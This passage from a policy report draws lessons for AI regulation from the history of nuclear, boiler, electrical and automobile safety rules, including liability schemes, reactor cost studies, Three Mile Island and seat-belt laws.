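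In 1968 most nuclear plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1% of the amount allowed in gases. But the Commission could no longer reassure people about safety, because it also promoted nuclear power. One student who heard a laboratory scientist debate a critic found the scientist convincing but refused to believe him because he worked for the government. Walker and Wellock add that the Vietnam War had made Americans distrust official institutions in general.

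In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and weapons.

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this. The Spectator essay that praises the regulation of electricity by industry notes that many energy analysts blame centralised authority, under both commissions, for the slowdown in new plants. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 act as a model because it combined a single federal regulator with encouragement for commercial development. But that combination discredited the first Commission. The history is stronger evidence against making a safety regulator responsible for winning a technological race than it is for or against having a single regulator.

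### Who carries the duty

The main duties fall on the operator, usually a utility. It holds the licence, trains the staff, admits the inspectors and pays for repairs. The vendor that designs the reactor has fewer duties, though since 1974 the law has required suppliers to report serious safety defects. Since 1989 the vendor has also been able to ask the NRC to certify a standard design, so that each buyer doesn't need a new review of the same questions.

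Liability is divided in a similar way. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which the industry thought too little for a serious accident. General Electric, a vendor, told Congress it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover. Walker and Wellock say the act's sponsor chose that figure rather arbitrarily. The operator arranges the insurance, but it covers anyone who is legally responsible, so it would pay victims even if the vendor had made the mistake.

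Today each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per reactor. If an accident costs more, every other operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. By Shavell's reasoning, this cap on liability makes operators less careful than they would be if they had to pay for all the damage. But sharing the cost also gives each operator a financial reason to care about the safety of other operators' reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a proposal to adapt this kind of scheme to catastrophic AI accidents.

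How this division applies to AI depends on who runs the model. A company that trains a model and serves it from its own computers resembles both the vendor, because it designed the system, and the operator, because it runs the system day to day. A hospital that sends it patients' notes is closer to a customer of the power company. Putting the main duties on the operator would therefore put them on the developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it becomes only a vendor, and whoever runs a copy becomes the operator. The nuclear precedent therefore supports developer-level rules for hosted models, but supports them much less when anyone can download the model.

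A company that both develops and runs an AI model learns of faults directly, whereas a reactor vendor depends on its customers' reports. But the AI company has no buyer comparable to a utility, which has good reason to question a vendor's safety claims before spending billions on a reactor.

### The same radiation under use-level rules

Besides reactors, nuclear regulation covers the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer and factories use to measure the thickness of steel or paper. A licence for these sources covers a particular use. A medical licence, for example, requires qualified physicians and someone responsible for radiation safety. Since 1959 states have been able to take over this licensing by agreement with the federal government. About 40 have done so, and they oversee nearly nine in ten of these licences.

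| Product | Maker's duties | User's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Report defects; may seek approval of a standard design | Hold a federal licence, admit inspectors, carry insurance |
| Radiotherapy source | Obtain a safety review of the device and a licence to distribute it | Hold a licence for medical use and employ qualified staff |
| Industrial gauge | Obtain a safety review and a licence to distribute it | For many types, follow standard conditions without applying for a licence |
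| Household smoke detector | Hold a licence to distribute it | None |

Millions of homes have smoke detectors that contain a small amount of radioactive material. Inspecting every home would cost far more than the risk justifies, so the government licenses the distributor instead of regulating households. The earlier worked example led to the same conclusion for AI once there were many deployers. Hospital radiotherapy sources are much more dangerous and there are fewer of them, so the government can afford to regulate both the maker and the user.

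A fatal accident in 1992 shows why regulators want both safe equipment and careful use. At a cancer clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, a wire broke and left a highly radioactive source inside a patient. The room's radiation alarm went off, but the staff assumed it was faulty and did not check her with a hand-held meter. She died within days, and the source exposed more than 90 other people to radiation. A stronger wire would have prevented the accident, and a check with the meter would have caught it in time.

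### How reactors differ from AI

A reactor's main product is electricity, which is the same whether it comes from uranium or coal, so regulators can deal with nuclear safety at the plant and ignore how people use the power. But a language model's output can carry the model's faults into a diagnosis or a loan decision. In this respect AI is more like radioactive materials, which many kinds of users handle directly.

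Reactors are also easy to find. The United States has about 94 of them, on known sites, and they need a fuel that governments track. Nobody can count the copies of a model whose weights are public. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips the way governments control uranium, but chips emit no radiation to detect, and restricting them does not affect models already released. She also lists as differences that AI is developing faster and that private companies dominate it, whereas the government controlled nuclear technology early on.

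Engineers agree on what a reactor's worst failures look like and can estimate how likely they are. Some of the works Hatz reviews propose requiring AI developers to prove, as nuclear operators must, that their risks stay below a set level. This requirement would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive people or help with an attack.

Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, disputes the claim that nuclear technology differs from AI in having a sharp line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they may have to do the same for AI.

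### What reactors cost

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005*, calculated the cost of generating electricity at 99 American reactors, including construction, fuel and operation. Costs ranged from roughly 3 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 dollars. Many reactors were competitive, but a minority, mostly finished late, were extremely expensive. The study shows how much a utility could lose on a reactor, but it does not isolate the reasons.

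*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. It uses "overnight" construction costs, which leave out interest. American reactors begun in 1967 cost about $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those begun around 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Some of the reactors still under construction at the time of the accident eventually cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half over four decades. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus conclude that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

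Critics replied in the same journal the next year. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, that early demonstration reactors distort the trends, and that outsiders could not check the Korean figures. Gilbert and colleagues similarly objected to leaving out interest and cost overruns. Lovering and her co-authors answered that overnight costs are the right measure for comparing construction across countries with different interest rates. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power.

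An example shows how much the dispute over interest matters. Suppose a plant's overnight cost is $4 billion, and the utility spends it evenly over construction and borrows at 8%. If construction takes five years, the utility owes about $4.9 billion when the plant opens. If it takes ten, the utility owes about $6 billion. The overnight cost excludes interest, so it would omit the more than $1 billion added by the delay, whether the cause was licensing or a shortage of welders.

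*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) came closest to separating the causes of rising construction costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues broke five decades of American costs into components and modelled why each one changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. But these categories overlap with regulation, because some of the supervisors were there to document compliance with the rules.

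### How much of the cost came from regulation

Regulation did raise costs. After each major controversy or accident, the NRC or its predecessor required changes, and utilities sometimes had to tear out finished work. Such changes are especially expensive late in construction, when a utility has already borrowed most of the money and must pay interest during the delay.

Reactor costs began rising before the NRC existed, so the timing does not support blaming the industry's decline on an overcautious new agency alone. Costs were already rising steeply for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, when the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power. Some of those reactors were still under construction after 1974, so the NRC may have added to their cost. Interest rates then rose sharply, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Some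 utilities delayed plants they no longer needed, which added to their interest costs.

Management also mattered, since utilities under the same federal rules got very different results. Florida Power & Light built the second reactor at St. Lucie in about six years for roughly $1.4 billion and opened it in 1983. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had a slightly smaller reactor, cost nearly $6 billion and never entered commercial service, partly because the local government refused to cooperate on evacuation plans.

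Design changes also raised costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found in French and American data that building the same model repeatedly with the same engineering firm reduced costs, while innovation tended to increase them. The NRC approved standard designs to encourage such repetition. But the two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia used a certified design and still cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Their builders had begun work before finishing many of the detailed drawings.

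South Korea also licensed its reactors, but it kept costs low. A state-controlled utility ordered a series of similar reactors from the same domestic suppliers, so workers and managers could apply what they learned at one site to the next. This suggests that costs can fall under a licensing system. However, in 2012 and 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the authorities shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts. Nobody has shown how much the weak checks on suppliers reduced costs.

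None of these studies gives a reliable figure for regulation's share of American nuclear costs, but they suggest that changing requirements for one-off projects cost more than stable requirements for a repeated design. Licensing every new AI model could therefore be expensive, because developers replace their models within months and would have little chance to repeat an approved design. A rule on a developer's procedures would avoid some of that cost.

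### Before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and most studies have found no detectable increase in cancer.

The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant supplied by the same vendor, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time the Pennsylvania reactor failed. The vendor had information from several plants that no single operator had, yet the legal duty to report defects did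 not result in a warning to operators. The case is some of the best nuclear evidence for developer-level rules on reporting incidents.

President Carter's commission of inquiry blamed the operators' training, the utility, the vendor and the NRC. It thought the NRC had focused too much on equipment and too little on the people running it. In response, the NRC tightened its requirements for training and control rooms, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member and gives it a confidential rating, which affects its insurance premiums.

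Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes much of the industry's improvement to INPO. Executives knew that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, so they put pressure on the worst performers. But INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that its management was at fault, and senior executives left. INPO had good information but needed a regulator that could close the plant. The AI accord of September 2026 provides for auditors but gives no regulator that power.

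Routine performance improved substantially. Annual emergency shutdowns per plant fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s. INPO and stricter federal rules arrived together, so these figures do not show how much each contributed. Many utilities also sold their reactors to specialised companies from the late 1990s. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared plants that were sold with plants that were not, and found no decline in safety after the sales and some signs of improvement. Companies lose revenue whenever a reactor stops, so they have a reason to prevent breakdowns apart from regulation.

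Good averages can also hide a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The NRC had let the operator postpone the inspection that would have found the cavity.

### What one accident can show

American commercial reactors had operated for a combined total of roughly 500 years before the Three Mile Island meltdown, and they have operated for about 4,500 since without another. This record is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it seems. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown in those 5,000 reactor-years would still have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first 500. The comparison also favours the later period, because the accident determined where that period begins.

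The years without a meltdown are also consistent with a wide range of risks. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing has happened in 4,500 reactor-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 4,500, or one in 1,500. With 94 reactors, that would mean a meltdown about every 16 years. The actual risk may be a hundred times lower, and engineers' models suggest that it is far below this limit, but the accident record alone cannot confirm it. Shutdowns and equipment failures are frequent enough to measure, and they are useful evidence about the risk of a meltdown if they share causes with meltdowns. AI regulators will also have trouble estimating the risk of disasters from the accident record, and there will be less agreement about which small failures to count.

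Accident statistics also leave out the harm from not building plants. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal and other fuels that pollute the air. If regulation stopped safe reactors from replacing coal plants, it led to deaths as well as higher costs. The size of that harm depends on how many cancelled reactors would have been built under lighter rules, which the cost studies cannot determine.

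### The rewriting of the rules since 2024

American politicians of both parties have concluded that the NRC is too slow. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 reduced licensing fees for advanced reactors and offered prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The NRC says the act also led it to change its mission statement, which since January 2025 has recognised the agency's role in "enabling" nuclear technology. The change moves the NRC towards the old Commission's duty to promote the industry, though it falls well short of that duty.

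President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required licensing decisions within 18 months, and companion orders that opened the way for the Energy and Defense departments to authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Executive Order 14300 also required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules, which meant 23 February and 23 November 2026.

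The agency missed both deadlines for its most important rules. It published its main proposal on reactor licensing in July 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final version for 26 February 2027. New radiation standards, general rules for materials licences and changes to medical licensing were also due in February or March. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had expected the rule on environmental reviews in June 2026, but by September the date had slipped to February 2027. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

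The NRC has completed some rules. In March 2026 it adopted Part 53, a voluntary route to a licence for new types of reactor. Applicants using it rely more on calculations of accident probability and less on detailed prescriptions (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In October the agency finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy or Defense departments. Applicants must still identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). A November rule sets deadlines for deciding contested licence hearings and sorts cases into three tracks by complexity (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

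Another November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The old Commission had overridden this committee's warning about the Michigan reactor. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and lose its automatic role in licence renewals, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Nieh says it will focus the committee's expertise on new and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman says only that the rule reflects the committee's mission of giving the NRC expert advice.

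The agency's independence is also in dispute. Its regulations now go to the White House for review, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September that the president's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence. Nieh rejected this in his interview with Murphy, saying the agency still makes its own decisions. The agency has also lost experienced senior staff. One commissioner told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

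Faster licensing would shorten only part of the wait for a new reactor. Vogtle's owners received their licence in February 2012, but the second of their new reactors did not begin commercial operation until April 2024.

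## Boilers, electricity and cars: accident statistics under rules for makers and users

Boilers, electric wiring and cars have killed people often enough that researchers can compare deaths before and after a change in the law, whereas reactor meltdowns are too rare to show whether a rule made them less likely. For cars, researchers can also roughly separate the effect of rules for manufacturers from the effect of rules for drivers.

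### Steam boilers

Steamboats carried much of America's passenger traffic in the early nineteenth century, and the fastest boat usually got the business. Crews raced each other, and their boilers often burst. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents told Congress that 233 explosions since 1816 had killed 2,562 people, or nearly 80 a year.

Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, after all four boilers of the Moselle exploded at once that April and about 150 people died or went missing. The law required owners to get a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. Judges knew little about boilers, and the law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which excluded many of the people who knew more. Inspectors had to confirm that a boiler was safe, but the law did not define "safe", so standards varied from port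 to port. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence in a lawsuit. By Shavell's reasoning, this should have made owners more careful, but explosions continued.

In July 1852 the steamboat Henry Clay caught fire while racing a rival down the Hudson. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a far more detailed law than the existing one 33 days later. It listed the permitted boiler materials and made inspectors test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure. It also regulated the people who ran the equipment, requiring engineers and pilots to have a licence for the first time.

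Historians count more than 1,000 deaths from steamboat explosions in the five years up to 1852 and a few hundred in the five years from 1854. The law probably caused some of the drop, because a pressure test can find a weak boiler before it bursts. But Congress acted after an unusually bad run of accidents, and such a run tends to end even if nobody intervenes. At the average rate of earlier years, explosions would have killed about 400 people in five years, so the drop from that rate is much smaller. There were also many more steamboats in the 1850s than in the 1820s, so the risk per voyage fell by more than the number of deaths did, though railways were starting to take passengers away.

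One disaster could also outweigh years of improvement. In April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. An estimated 1,700 died, about two-thirds as many as had died in all the explosions from 1816 to 1848. The boat was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, which the 1852 law should have kept out of service. Congress's next law, in 1871, concentrated on enforcement. It created a national inspection service, set uniform qualifications for inspectors and let them limit the number of passengers.

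These laws did not apply to boilers on land. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote construction rules for boilers, other states began to write different ones, and manufacturers faced building a separate design for each state. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code, which most states eventually adopted. The code puts the same duties on a boilermaker whether the boiler will heat a school or drive a mill, while state inspection laws put further duties on the owner. Explosions became rare, even though engineers later used much higher pressures. However, insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors in the same decades, so we don't know how much the code contributed to the improvement.

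### Electricity as an input

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. The essay in The Spectator cites building codes and rules for toasters as evidence that governments did well to regulate electricity industry by industry. An article for CEPA, a think tank, claims more broadly that governments left steam and electricity themselves unregulated and regulated only particular applications, after their dangers had become visible. Its author is a consultant who has advised clients on telecom and technology policy.

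The broader claim is only partly true of steam. Congress waited until steamboats had been exploding for two decades, but the engineers' code covered the boiler itself, which was the dangerous part in almost every use.

The United States has never had a single regulator for electricity. Several bodies regulate it, and most of their rules apply to makers and suppliers.

| Type of rule | Who has to comply | Does it depend on the final use? |
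|---|---|---|
| Appliance standard | Manufacturer | Only on the type of product |
| Wiring code | Builder or electrician | Slightly; bathrooms, for example, need extra protection |
| Utility commission's orders | Power company | Rarely |
| Workplace safety rule | Employer | Yes |

A toaster's manufacturer has to make sure that it doesn't electrocute anyone, while its owner has almost no legal duties when using it. Many appliance standards are officially voluntary, but retailers, insurers and local codes often require them. Much the same wiring code applies to homes, shops and factories, and a circuit breaker cuts off an overloaded circuit whatever the owner has plugged in. The Spectator's examples are therefore good evidence for regulating electricity at several points, but they give little support for leaving manufacturers unregulated.

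How this applies to AI depends on which company corresponds to the developer. A toaster manufacturer relies on a power company's electricity, much as a software firm might build a medical product on another company's language model. The model's developer is therefore more like the power company than the toaster manufacturer. State commissions regulate power companies closely, but mostly over prices and reliability, because a power company can do little to make a toaster safe. A model developer has more influence over its customers' products, since it can train the model to refuse a request or to be more cautious.

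Governments did regulate suppliers when the supply was dangerous. In October 1889, a tangle of overhead wires in New York electrocuted a lineman in front of a large crowd, and the city forced companies to take down unsafe lines and put cables underground. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, wanted to go further and limit voltages by law, which would have crippled the alternating current business of his rival George Westinghouse. CEPA cites their rivalry as a warning that competitors exaggerate the dangers of each other's products.

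The Spectator gives no accident figures to support its case for regulating electricity by industry, but accidental electrocutions in the United States fell by more than half between the 1970s and the 2000s, while electricity use more than doubled. One likely reason is the ground-fault interrupter, which cuts the power when current leaks through a person's body. The wiring code began to require it in some locations around 1970. Better-insulated tools and federal workplace rules probably helped too.

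These figures cannot show that a single regulator would have done worse, because the country never tried one. Ontario comes closer, with an Electrical Safety Authority that enforces the wiring code, licenses electrical contractors and oversees the safety of appliances and the distribution network. The Spectator considers the task too complex for a single department, but Ontario's experience suggests that one body can at least manage most of the safety rules.

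### Separate rules for cars and drivers

Cars provide a better test, because crashes are common and American law clearly divides the duties between makers and users. In the early 1960s officials mostly blamed crashes on drivers. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the manufacturers, and in 1966 Congress authorised national safety standards for new vehicles, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not license each model the way the NRC licenses reactors. It tests some vehicles afterwards and can order recalls.

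The first standards took effect in January 1968. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the early requirements included seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel, a dual braking system, a windscreen that resists penetration and a steering column that absorbs energy. The old column was essentially a rigid pole that a frontal crash could push towards the driver.

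States regulate drivers. By about 1960 all of them examined new drivers before granting a licence. They had long prohibited drunk driving, but they enforced the ban much more strictly from the 1980s. The proportion of traffic deaths involving an alcohol-impaired driver fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. Changes in the population and in where people drive make it hard to say how many lives these laws saved. The effect of seat-belt laws is easier to measure, because observers at the roadside can count who is wearing a belt.

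### How the government counted lives saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. He did the study for NHTSA, which was therefore judging its own standards, but he explains his method in enough detail for others to check it.

Kahane began with studies of how much each technology reduces the risk of death. For the steering column, NHTSA compared model year 1966 cars, mostly with the rigid pole, with model year 1968 cars, which had the new design. In frontal crashes of the older cars, 2,119 drivers and 1,048 passengers died, or 2.02 drivers for each passenger. In the newer cars, 2,573 drivers and 1,463 passengers died, or 1.76 drivers for each passenger. The new column protects only the driver, so the fall in the ratio suggests that it cut driver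 deaths by 13%. A comparison with drivers killed in side and rear crashes gave 11%, and Kahane used the average, 12.1%.

Kahane then worked backwards from actual deaths. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in frontal crashes in cars with air bags and the new steering column, 510 would have died without the air bags, which cut such deaths by about a quarter. Without belts as well, 879 would have died, and with the old steering column too, 1,000. The three technologies would therefore have saved 619 people. He admits that this involves a "leap of faith", since nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died.

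Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54%. Steering columns saved about 80,000 people, frontal air bags 43,000 and child seats 10,000. These shares, but not the total, depend on the order in which the analysis removes the technologies. Kahane's figure for belts in 2012 is about a quarter higher than NHTSA's official one, because his method also credits belts with protecting people whom newer technologies would have saved in the same crash.

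The total overstates what federal rules on manufacturers achieved by themselves. It includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers installed before they had to, such as the new steering column that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors put in all their North American cars for the 1967 model year. It also includes all the lives saved by seat belts, which work only if people fasten them. Technologies that require no effort from the occupant account for only about 45% of the total.

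### The seat belt

Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models. The first belt laws were state rules for makers, and by 1964 about half the states required new cars to have belts or at least the fittings for them. Federal standards required belts in all new cars from 1968 and a combined lap and shoulder belt in the front seats from September 1973.

Most people did not wear their seat belts. Belt use fell from 19% in 1976 to 11% by 1979, even as owners scrapped older cars that lacked the combined lap and shoulder belt.

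The government first tried to get people to wear seat belts by regulating the car. From September 1973, new cars had to have an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Many drivers hated it, and in October 1974 the government replaced the requirement with a warning lasting four to eight seconds. The interlock might have saved more lives than any other standard of its time, but only if the public had tolerated it.

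In July 1984 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic seat belts. It promised to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws that met its conditions by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for these laws because requiring drivers to wear belts could free them from the order. Too few of the laws met the conditions, so carmakers had to install air bags or automatic belts anyway. Their campaign is a reason to be careful when AI companies recommend rules on users, though the belt laws worked very well.

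The first state law requiring seat belt use took effect in New York in December 1984. Belt use in the state's front seats rose from 16% to 57%, then slipped to about three times its original level. The law saved an estimated 220 lives in 1985. By 1987, 29 states, including the ten largest, had similar laws.

| Year | Rules in force | Belt use | Lives saved by all vehicle technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
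| 1976 | Combined belts in new cars | 19% | 3,240 |
| 1982 | The same, with more of these cars on the road | 11% | 4,057 |
| 1984 | First state belt law in December | 14% | 4,835 |
| 1987 | Belt laws in 29 states | 42% | 9,992 |
| 1994 | Belt laws in nearly every state | 58% | 15,263 |
| 2004 | Police in 22 states can stop a car for this offence alone | 80% | 28,253 |
| 2012 | Police in 33 states can do so | 86% | 27,621 |

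The figures for belt use up to 1987 come from a survey of drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones come from a national survey of people in front seats. The gap between the two sets of figures is small compared with the rise in belt use that followed the laws.

NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. If everyone has equally dangerous crashes, belts prevent about 6% of deaths when 14% of people wear them and 39% when 86% do. Cars changed little between 1984 and 1987, so most of the rapid gain between those years came from rules on users. But those rules would have achieved nothing if manufacturers had not already installed the belts.

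Belt use has continued to rise. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts it at 91.3%. It was 91.9% in states where police can stop a driver for not wearing a belt and 88.7% in the rest, including New Hampshire, where adults may legally ride without one. States with stricter laws may also have more cautious drivers, so the law might not explain the whole gap. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 people that year and would have saved another 2,804 if everyone had worn one.

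People who still refuse to wear seat belts are in unusual danger. According to the National Safety Council, unbelted people accounted for 48.4% of occupant deaths in the 2024 data, although only about 9% of people in front seats went without a belt. If their crashes were like everyone else's, they would account for only 15 to 20% of deaths. Part of the gap arises because the survey of belt use covers only front seats in the daytime. The rest suggests that drivers who go unbelted despite the laws also drive more dangerously. Deployers that ignore a rule on AI may likewise be among the more reckless, in which case protections built into the model would matter most for their customers.

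Rules for manufacturers can also go wrong when they are based on a wrong assumption about users. Because so many Americans didn't wear seat belts, federal tests required air bags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. The bags had to inflate with great force, and some of them killed children in the front seat. In March 1997 NHTSA relaxed the test so that carmakers could install less forceful bags. It could correct the mistake within a few years because every death was recorded.

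### Do safer cars encourage dangerous driving?

Kahane's estimate assumes that people would have driven the same way without the new equipment. This is doubtful for 1984 to 1987, when belt use rose fastest. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants increased over that period from 30,177 to 33,334. His model implies that they would otherwise have risen by 24%, although Americans drove only about 12% further. Cheap petrol and a growing economy may have put riskier drivers on the road. People may also have driven less carefully once they felt safer.

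The economist Sam Peltzman had made this argument in 1975 about the original federal standards. He used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and found that total deaths were no lower than predicted. He claimed that fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more deaths among people outside them, according to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977). He tentatively explained this by suggesting that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash drive more "intensely" (Essential Scholars, 2023).

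His data ended in 1972, when many cars on the road had been built before the standards took effect. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies prevented only about 5% of occupant deaths that year. An effect this small is hard to separate from those of other things that change traffic deaths, such as the number of teenage drivers. Motorcycling was also growing quickly, which would have increased deaths outside cars regardless of how car drivers behaved.

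Later studies disagree about how much drivers compensate. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation but concluded that the engineering benefits far exceeded it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers, because national totals can mix the effect of a device with the habits of the people who buy it. It found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which supports Peltzman.

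Motor racing gives him some support too. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. In American stock-car racing, however, a compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, even though accidents per race went up. Racing drivers also gain much more than commuters do from exchanging safety for speed.

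Evidence from belt laws suggests that ordinary drivers take only slightly more risk when they wear belts. NHTSA compared drivers and passengers in the same crashes and found that belts cut the risk of death by about 48%, but this method ignores any change in how often people crash. The agency also looked at 11 countries and Canadian provinces that had passed belt laws, where more dangerous driving would have made the fall in deaths smaller. That fall implied that belts were 47% effective. The close match may be partly luck, since people who obey a new law may be safer drivers, but it makes it unlikely that riskier driving cancels much of the benefit of belts.

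Peltzman's claim also fits poorly with the longer record. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies and greater belt use roughly halved an occupant's risk per mile from 1983 to 2012. Drivers would have cancelled this out only if the risk from everything else, including their own behaviour, had doubled, but it fell by about 16%. Better roads and medical care could have hidden some extra recklessness, but probably not enough to offset the safety gains. Pedestrian deaths fell from about 8,000 in 1980 to 4,800 in 2012, though they have since risen sharply.

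A doctor who believes that an AI model has become more reliable may check its summaries less carefully, and a regulator who measures only the model's error rate would miss this.

### Why the federal government regulates the car and states regulate the driver

Manufacturers sell the same car throughout the country, and 50 different designs would be expensive. The 1966 law therefore preempts state standards that differ from a federal standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Under the law, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from lawsuits. This keeps the additional pressure that Shavell wanted, although courts have blocked some suits that conflicted with a federal standard. States regulate driving because it happens locally and they already have the police, courts and licensing offices to deal with it. Some proposals for AI law would similarly have the federal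 government regulate models and the states regulate their uses.

The federal government has influenced how states regulate drivers. A companion law of 1966 made some highway money conditional on state safety programmes, and in 1984 Congress used the same method to raise the drinking age to 21.

Rules for users can also take effect faster than rules for makers. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in every new car and light truck by 2012 but in only about a fifth of all such vehicles on the road. A seat-belt law could change behaviour in existing cars within months. This advantage is much smaller for AI that a developer hosts itself, because the developer can update the model for all its customers at once.

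Self-driving cars make it harder to separate rules for makers from rules for users, because the company that designs the software also does the driving. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department, which also licenses human drivers, suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software, under the federal system for defective vehicles.

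## Biotechnology: countries that regulated the same science differently

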